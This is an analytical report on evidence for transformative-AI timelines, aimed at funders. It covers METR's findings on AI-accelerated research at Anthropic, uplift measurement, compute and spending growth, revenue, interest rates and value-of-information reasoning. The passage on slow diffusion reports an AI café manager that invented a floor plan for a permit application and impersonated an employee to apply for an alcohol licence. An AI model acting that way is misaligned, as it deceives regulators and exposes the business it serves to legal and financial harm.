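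Readers can't check the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that these details could help other developers go faster.

The last of these matters most for the feedback. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Without that analysis, funders can treat the finding only as the judgement of well-informed outsiders, which deserves some weight but much less than published data would.

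The public also learned of the acceleration late. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

Anthropic has a formal threshold close to that number. It requires overall progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. In the example above, that delay is longer than the second half of the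 journey, though it would matter little if TAI were ten years away.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

The AI Futures Project used METR's two central figures, a factor of two and an 80% share for AI, to estimate an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, which prompted it to change its forecast in November. Splitting the factor of two 80/20 in the exponent gives a similar result, with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 for AI and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 for everything else. The 80% is METR's subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

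Tadepalli thinks the guess is too high because METR ruled out faster growth only in training computation, and computation for experiments could have grown faster than usual. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which experimental computation at twice its trend level would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. Anthropic would have good reason to provide this extra computation, since more productive researchers can use more experiments. AI would then still be part of the cause, but the feedback would depend on how much computation the company could buy.

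The blogger nostalgebraist gave another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing research, because the AI of 2024 wasn't good enough.

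This would explain why METR's estimate is lower for the whole industry than for Anthropic. It doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then, and METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning that outsiders haven't. But the public index isn't enough to determine whether AI's contribution has grown. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well. Such a jump wouldn't recur every year.

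If Anthropic's new pace is a late benefit from reasoning models, it will hold steady until Anthropic exhausts the method, whereas a feedback loop in AI research would keep increasing it.

### What the companies report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from Anthropic's automation figures and project that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in late 2027.

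The share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of their time checking AI's results.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code to serve models. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the 46% would rise if researchers got better at predicting what the agents can do.

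Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which it attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

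In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he meant something broader than a measurable acceleration, and the index is better evidence than his remark.

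Tadepalli adds that Google has caught up with its rivals in public models, which is surprising if the best internal models give their owners a growing advantage. Google's internal models may still be behind. But its progress shows that a company can catch up in public models without an acceleration like the one METR describes, so funders shouldn't assume that the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's pace.

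### Why uplift is hard to measure

The cleanest way to measure whether AI speeds up work is a randomised experiment. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI on. The programmers took about 20% longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thinks are too low. Programmers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part, because they would have to do some of their work without it. As AI gets more useful, the people with the largest uplift are the least likely to take part, so even a well-run trial can miss a rapid increase in uplift.

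Surveys don't have that problem, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that failed in the first experiment. The uplift of 12 came from polls that Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that AI was far from automating research. METR considered the sample too small, the possible answers too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes account of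 Anthropic's planned corrections, no longer faults the presentation of the evidence but still recommends a larger and more detailed survey.

Asking people what they would give up for better AI may produce more careful answers. The median researcher at OpenAI would sacrifice 30% of the team's computation or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3. He assumes that doubling a team's size speeds up research about as much as making its members 1.4 times faster, so losing 40% of the team has the same effect as slowing everyone down by a factor of 1.3. By the same reasoning, if AI had made a company's researchers seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98% of them than lose the AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept that trade.

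But OpenAI asked about the advantage over GPT-5.2, itself a capable AI, not over having no AI. The 1.3 therefore leaves out what earlier models contributed and isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 12. It is closer to METR's measure of how much faster Anthropic has become since October 2025. Tadepalli estimates that an uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true uplift to be higher, but not high enough to explain most of the acceleration.

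OpenAI's spending is harder to exaggerate. Its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. The AI costs OpenAI less than that to run, but a company is unlikely to let its researchers use that much just to speed up their work by a few per cent.

### From uplift to a date

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used coding uplift to forecast the Automated Coder. Its simple version needs only the present uplift U, the uplift T at which the milestone arrives, and the time D in which (uplift − 1) doubles. The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all. The wait is:

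D × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1). That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present uplift is instead 1.2, the top of METR's experimental range, the quantity has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Date |
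|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

The target matters much less here than for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value the team's full model implies, delays the date by only four months, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 21. Kokotajlo's published median, November 2027, is earlier than the date in the first row partly because the full model shortens the doubling time as AI takes over more of the coding.

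The doubling time is also the least certain input. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the Mythos model was ahead of its trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The last row of the table uses a doubling time close to the one the surveys imply.

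When uplift is close to 1, even constant exaggeration by staff changes the doubling time a lot, although the team argued that it would matter little unless it was getting worse. If staff overstated their speed by 20% in both surveys, uplift actually rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the doubling time was little more than one month. Funders should put more trust in a series that starts from an uplift of 2 or more, because a small error in the first survey then has less effect on the trend.

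The same formula can be applied to the dispute over METR's findings. If AI already makes Anthropic's researchers ten times faster, as Cotra estimates, and speeds up coding by the same factor, the target of 20 would be reached in April 2027, five months after November 2026. With an uplift of 1.3, it would be reached in May 2029, after 30 months. Both dates may be somewhat late, because coding uplift is probably higher than the uplift for research as a whole. Better measurement of the present uplift would therefore narrow this forecast by about two years, and the companies could do much of the measuring.

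### How the feedback could stall

The clearest sign of a stall would be AI leading more and more of the research while models improve no faster. Cotra's argument implies that sustaining a doubled pace of progress takes more and more labour, because new discoveries get harder. If Claude led 60% of Anthropic's research next August and the company's index was still rising at today's rate, the extra help would only be offsetting the growing difficulty. If the index was rising more slowly than today, that would be even stronger evidence of a stall, unless the company had slowed down on purpose.

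A second possibility is that computation limits progress. If Anthropic's progress slowed whenever its supply of computation for experiments stopped growing, even as its researchers reported higher uplift, Tadepalli's explanation would look right. Outsiders could see this only if the companies published how they divide their computation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computation between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

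Progress can appear to stall when models approach the maximum score on the tests used to measure it. METR notes that this is happening on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A flattening index is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown unless its tests still leave room for higher scores.

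Even with good tests, it takes time to tell whether the acceleration was a one-time change or is continuing. Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year. Over the next year, it should rise by another 29 points if the change was one-time, or by about 42 if the pace doubles again. After six months, the two predictions differ by less than three points, or about five weeks of progress at the current rate. A funder of schools can wait the full year, but a safety funder whose grants take a year to have an effect would get the answer too late, because under the faster prediction the period those grants were meant to prepare for would already have begun.

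## What do investment, revenue and use in the economy tell us?

AI companies can keep their research private, but they can't easily hide data centres, and the largest companies publish accounts. Chips, electricity and capital spending limit what a company can build, so they provide evidence about when a capability will arrive. Revenue depends on the AI already on sale, so it provides evidence about deployment. Changes in output and jobs provide evidence about whether AI is transforming the economy.

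Sarma and colleagues treat heavy investment in AI as an informed bet by people with their own money at stake, but that bet can pay off without TAI, so the investment isn't itself a forecast of TAI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimates that the big technology companies are investing about $600 billion in AI this year and need roughly that much yearly revenue to earn a good return. Revenue could reach that level after another couple of years of growth at the present rate, even if AI is still only a very useful tool.

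### How fast computing power and spending are growing

Most of the current growth rates come from two sources. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates who uses the world's AI chips, and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the quarterly capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
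| Computation in the largest training runs | about 5-fold | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 | Epoch AI |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3-fold | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| New AI computing capacity added each quarter | about 2.5-fold | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending of the four companies | 1.84-fold | year to the third quarter of 2026 | Fitzgerald |

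The last two rows are consistent with each other. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 1.84 times the money should buy about 2.4 times the computing power. The upper rows are higher because OpenAI has taken a growing share of the world's chips, and a developer can put a growing share of its own chips into training.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power can grow for ever. Together they used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, they would be using about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

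Computing capacity is a better indicator than spending, because prices change. According to EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*, Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion and cited the rising cost of memory. An increase like that may add little computing capacity.

### Must growth slow around 2030?

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), argues that growth in AI computing power will probably slow after 2028. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Once they take up nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If ASML can support only 20% more chips a year from 2029, and each year's chips are 30% better, computing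 power will grow by about 50% a year instead of tripling.

Electricity could also run short. At current chip sales, AI will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that, if the trend at the time it was written continued, the cost of a single training system would rise from $140 billion in 2028 to $770 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is slightly more than the four companies' combined capital spending for 2026.

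If this is right, the next few years will be unusually informative, as in the threshold model. Fivefold annual growth covers 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and 50% annual growth covers 0.18, so four years at the slower rate would test about as many possible thresholds as one year does now. 80,000 Hours gives rough probabilities of 40% for transformative systems within the next few years, 30% for a later arrival before 2036, and 30% for any other outcome. It warns that each figure could easily move by 25 percentage points.

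Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower growth would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computing power. It follows that:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

Here c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. If computing power goes from tripling each year to growing by 50% a year, a doubling time of four months becomes 4 × ln 3 / ln 1.5, or about 11 months. A target seven doublings away, such as completing tasks that take a working year, would then take more than six years to reach instead of 28 months. Using OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, Whitfill and colleagues found that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implied.

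They checked the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training computation. Time horizons rose with computation roughly as the model requires, though they levelled off somewhat at the highest amounts of computation. The assumption about algorithms is more doubtful. The model leaves out research labour, so it can't represent AI that speeds up AI research. A funder who accepts METR's findings at Anthropic should expect a shorter delay.

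### What the commitments of 2026 add

Money has been easier to raise than the argument suggests. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of data centres and equipment, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plans. Most of this debt was safer for lenders because Google or the chip company Broadcom had promised to cover part of any losses. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5% interest rather than the 5.75% charged with it. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

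Companies have also made commitments that extend well past 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that haven't started. Meta's lease obligations for data centres rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, according to EMARKETER. When Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion in October, it blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers, which suggests a shortage of capacity rather than money.

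The companies have less room to increase spending than before, however. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending at the five largest builders would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reported in October that this had happened. The companies have to fund further growth in spending from borrowing, new shares or AI revenue. Contrary to Epoch AI, The Information reports the view that capital is already the main bottleneck, and cites projections that imply nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030.

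Spending can be very large even as its growth slows. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, 37% more than in 2026. That is less than half of the latest growth rate. With chips improving by 30% a year, new capacity would grow 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up the spare chips, total spending would have to more than double every year to keep up their fourfold growth. Doubling every year from a trillion dollars in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output, which only an economy that AI had already begun to transform could pay for.

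A sharp slowdown looks unlikely before 2028 but likely by the early 2030s unless AI changes the economy first, and the date within that range is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time needed to build it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Companies could protect their largest training runs from a slowdown for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years.

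### What customers pay

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue times twelve, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May.

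Hardly anyone expected this, and neither did the superforecasters in Todd's scoring. A commenter under his 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Anthropic expected revenue of only $34.5 billion in 2027, which seemed far too little for a company on the verge of AGI. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already above that figure seven months before 2027 began.

The acceleration in total revenue is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company with $20 billion in revenue grew 3.5-fold every year and another with $5 billion grew tenfold every year, their total would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company had sped up. Higher margins can also add to revenue without any extra use. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose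 from 38% to over 70% in the year to May.

Chip rents help show whether demand is real. The rent for a given amount of computing power usually falls by about 30% a year, but the rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. The world's supply of AI computing power was tripling each year at the time, so demand must have grown even faster. Todd expects rents to approach office wages if AI becomes able to replace a remote worker. When he wrote, an H100 cost about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability, while American office workers earn about $50 an hour. A sustained rise towards that level would be strong evidence that AI had begun to do whole jobs, unless a supply shock, such as a conflict over Taiwan, had caused it.

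For its revenue-based forecast of the Automated Coder in August 2026, the AI Futures Project fitted a curve linking the Epoch Capabilities Index to the leading developer's revenue, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points the index gained. The index was gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guessed what the leading developer's revenue would be when an Automated Coder arrived.

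Suppose the answer is a trillion dollars a year, an invented figure, and the starting point is the roughly $65 billion that the largest company was earning in September 2026.

| Yearly revenue growth | Wait for $1 trillion | Extra wait if the target is $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 14 months | 4 months |
| 6-fold | 18 months | 5 months |
| 3.5-fold | 26 months | 7 months |

As with coding uplift, the growth rate matters more than the target. The team expected Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon, so it assumed five- to sevenfold growth. It also noted that revenue depends on margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research, that the relation between revenue and capability may not be exponential, and that revenue measures coding ability less directly than time horizons do. A chip shortage could hold revenue down while models kept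 improving, so a funder should lengthen a timeline in response to slow revenue growth only if chip rents are also falling.

### Use, productivity and jobs

Official surveys show a much slower change. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share rose to about 17%. Under both wordings, a firm that uses AI to draft an occasional email counts the same as one that uses it to automate half its work.

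Studies of AI's effect on employment disagree about young workers in particular occupations, but none has found a large effect on the labor market as a whole. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both studies predate the coding agents that spread from December 2025, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current AI.

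The clearest effect of AI in the national accounts in 2026 comes from spending to build it. Investment in data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter, twice its share before the boom, according to Epoch AI. This spending can raise GDP growth for a while even if nobody finds a good use for the chips.

At this level of use, we should expect AI to have only a small effect on productivity. If AI saved a quarter of the time on the 5.7% of work tasks that people did with its help by the end of 2025, it would save 1.4% of total working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in productivity growth.

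These data are weak evidence against the capability arriving early, because a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company while most firms still used last year's chatbot. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that it arrives in 2027, and thinks today's small economic effects were 95% likely if it is coming then and certain if it isn't. Observing those effects lowers the funder's probability only from 50% to 49%.

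The same data are stronger evidence about how long transformation takes. Suppose the funder considers a lag of a few years and a lag of a few decades equally likely, and thinks today's small effects are half as likely if the lag is short. The probability of a short lag then falls from 50% to 33%. These likelihoods are invented, and the assumption that a short lag makes small effects half as likely is easy to dispute. Firms may be using little AI because organisations are slow to change, or because today's AI isn't good enough for most of their work. Only slow organisational change would still delay transformation after better AI arrived.

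### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will be slow to adopt AI. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption, each of which has its own speed. Methods can improve within months, but a hospital also has to establish that a system is safe, change how its staff work and settle who is liable for mistakes. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades. Factories similarly gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust counts of users, because many people had tried generative AI by 2024 but used it for at most a few per cent of working hours.

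One reply, which Sarma and colleagues also give, is that AI could do some of the adapting itself. Unlike a dynamo, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI that matched a good remote worker could learn a firm's existing procedures as a new employee does. Another reply is that AI could speed up AI research without first spreading through the wider economy. AI companies use their own models straight away, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't prevent research from speeding up at Anthropic.

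The second reply is convincing about capability, so slow adoption elsewhere shouldn't reassure safety funders much. It does less to answer Narayanan and Kapoor on when transformation will happen, since hospitals, schools and courts would still have to change. The first reply depends on an AI that nobody sells yet. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI manages. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to apply for an alcohol licence. Within two months the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. In a test of month-long office projects, the best model fully completed only about 3% of the tasks.

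These failures suggest that limited ability explains part of today's slow adoption. If so, adoption could speed up suddenly once models can handle messy work. Wiblin would change his mind a lot if such a shop began to compete successfully with human managers. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be tested hardest if AI could clearly do whole jobs and most firms still hadn't adopted it several years later.

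### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. If investors expected TAI, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish develop this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They conclude that the low long-term rates of the time were evidence against short timelines. A simple version of the relationship is:

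r = ρ + h + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, h is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra percentage point of growth that is certain raises the interest rate by one point.

The effect is smaller when TAI is uncertain. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 20% a year halfway through the life of a ten-year bond. Average expected growth rises by 1.8 points, but the bond's yield rises by only about 1.3, because the bond is still worth a lot in the more likely case that people don't become rich. If the chance is 5%, the yield rises by about 0.3 points, which investors' views on inflation or government debt could easily mask. So low rates are better evidence against investors confidently expecting TAI than against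 their giving it a modest probability.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct sign in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which measures US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release made TAI look closer, the simple argument predicts that yields would have risen. In their model, the falls mean that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome, good or bad, was less likely. But a release moves prices only if it differs from what investors expected, so an impressive model could still disappoint them. There were also few releases, and other news in the same weeks could also have moved yields.

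Interest rates may also stay low even if some investors expect TAI. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. The gains may go to a few owners of AI companies while most savers see little growth. Investors who do expect TAI may lack the money to move a market as large as government bonds, or may prefer to buy shares in chip companies. Rates can also rise without investors expecting TAI, because companies are borrowing so much to build data centres. A funder should give bond yields some weight as evidence of what investors believe, but very little as a forecast of when AI will reach a given ability.

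### What would a fall in investment show?

Cuts in AI spending would lead many people to expect transformative AI later. How much later they should expect it depends on why spending was cut, and other prices would help to identify the reason.

| Cause of the fall | What else a funder should see | Change to the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, memory or power arrive late | Chip rents rise and order books stay full | Slightly later |
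| Lenders or shareholders lose patience | Borrowing gets dearer while AI revenue keeps growing | Later, mainly for dates after 2028 |
| Customers stop buying more | Chip rents, margins and revenue fall together | Much later, above all for the wider economy |
| Governments or companies slow AI on purpose | Announced limits on training or construction | Later for as long as the limits last |

Only weak demand would be direct evidence that AI is less useful than investors had hoped. In the other three cases, the delay would be real, but a funder would learn nothing about how much computing power TAI requires. Any effect on capabilities would probably also lag. Servers last about six years and many data centres are already under construction, so computing power would keep growing for some time after budgets fell. A company that already had AI able to do its research could continue that research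 on its existing chips, so a fall in investment would give a safety funder little reassurance about the following year.

A fall in share prices is weaker evidence still. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after its results in October 2026, partly because its advertising revenue was growing more slowly. But Alphabet kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion this year and still expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

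## Is it worth waiting for better information?

More evidence about transformative AI will arrive next year whether or not funders wait for it. Waiting makes sense only if that evidence could change what they fund and the improvement would outweigh the loss from delay.

### When evidence has value

The value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from seeing a piece of evidence before choosing. If a is the choice, U its benefit and S the evidence, then:

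value of information = E[maxₐ E(U | a, S)] − maxₐ E(U | a)

The first term is the expected benefit if the funder sees the evidence and then picks the best grant. The second is the expected benefit of the grant that looks best today. If the funder would pick the same grant after every possible result, the two terms are equal and the evidence has no value to that funder, however much it narrows the range of likely arrival dates.

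Suppose a funder can spend a budget on either a fast programme or a slow one. The fast programme yields 40 units of benefit within about a year. The slow one yields 5 units a year for 20 years, but stops if TAI arrives sooner. The funder thinks TAI is equally likely to arrive at the end of year 5 or some time after year 20.

The slow programme yields 25 if TAI comes early and 100 if it comes late, which averages 62.5, so a funder who has to choose now should pick it. A funder who knew the date would pick the fast programme in the early case and the slow one in the late case, for an average of 70.

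Real evidence is less reliable than that. Suppose a signal is right 90% of the time. If it points to early arrival, the slow programme is worth 32.5 on average, so the funder switches to the fast one, which is worth 40. If it points to late arrival, the funder stays with the slow programme, which is worth 92.5 on average. The average across the two cases is 66.25. If the signal is right only 80% of the time, the slow programme is still worth 40 when the signal points to early arrival, the same as the fast one, so the funder gains nothing by switching.

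| What the funder sees first | Expected benefit if waiting is free | If waiting costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chooses now) | 62.5 | 62.5 (no wait) |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| A signal that is right 90% of the time | 66.25 | 59.6 |
| The true date | 70 | 63 |

If waiting reduces the value by a tenth, even the 90% signal leaves the funder worse off than choosing now, and perfect knowledge leaves the funder only slightly better off.

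A tenth may overstate the loss from waiting for some funders. If this funder waits two years and both programmes are still available on the same terms, it loses only two years of the slow programme in the early case. The 90% signal then gives 65.75, so waiting is worthwhile. The loss is larger if good organisations close or delay their growth for lack of money, or if the grant has to take effect before TAI arrives.

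The value of better information also depends on the funder's starting probability. This funder should switch programmes only if the chance of early arrival is above 80%. Knowing the true date is worth 12 units if the funder starts at 80%, 7.5 at 50%, and 1.5 at 10%. Funders therefore gain the most from evidence when they are close to switching, and can mostly ignore it when their probability is far from the threshold.

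### Keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. A developer who floods a valley for a dam can't restore it after learning that people valued it more than expected, while one who waits can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) showed that the chance to learn more gives extra value to keeping a choice open. This extra value is called option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and an opportunity to learn.

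Option value can't justify waiting for evidence that wouldn't improve the decision. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value is distinct from the value of information but can't exceed it when the choice is between full development and none.

A funder can start spending and still keep the choice open. Suppose the funder in the example pays for the slow programme one year at a time and sees the 90% signal after the first year. If the signal points to early arrival, the funder has already gained 5 units and can move the remaining nineteen-twentieths of the budget to the fast programme, which yields another 38. The total is 43, compared with 40 for a funder who had waited. Averaged with the 92.5 from the late signal, this gives 67.75, which is better than a free wait. This works only if the slow programme delivers benefits every year and can be stopped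 at little cost, whereas a vaccine programme stopped halfway may deliver nothing.

Spending and waiting are also both hard to reverse. Economists who study pollution found no simple rule in favour of waiting, because a company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner plants, but nobody can quickly remove the pollution that builds up while it waits. Funders of AI safety face the same problem, since they can't take back a grant they have spent or go back and start a research team two years earlier.

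### How climate economists answered the question

Since the 1990s, climate economists have asked whether governments should cut emissions now or wait until they know how strongly the climate responds. Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, modelled a planner who doesn't know how much heat the ocean can absorb and learns from temperature records. Learning takes about 90 years in their model because random weather hides most of the signal. Leach (2004), in *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, found that learning could take thousands of years if the planner is uncertain about both how long a change in temperature persists and how strongly temperature responds to carbon.

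Waiting may still be useful despite those results, because a planner may not need to know the exact answer. In *Learning and Climate Feedbacks*, Kelly and Tan (2013) model a planner who also needs 50 to 100 years to learn the climate's sensitivity precisely. But policy depends mostly on the small chance that the sensitivity is extreme, and ordinary temperatures are evidence against that. The planner can expect to rule out the extreme values in about 17 years, and in less than a decade if the true sensitivity is moderate.

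Compared with a planner who is certain of the average sensitivity, this planner sets emissions 38% lower when there is no prospect of learning and about 19% lower when there is. After about 16 years of learning, emissions are typically close to what a planner who knew the true sensitivity would choose, although a lot of uncertainty remains.

Funders likewise need only enough evidence to change a grant. But Kelly and Tan's planner starts with half of the extra cuts, without waiting for the evidence, and adjusts them while learning.

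Funders are in a worse position than this planner in one respect. The planner can use temperatures to rule out extreme warming before it happens. For a safety funder, the extreme case is that TAI arrives within a few years. The signposts in earlier sections can make that more or less likely, but a funder can rule it out only once those years have passed without TAI. A funder who waits until then will have gone through the dangerous period unprepared.

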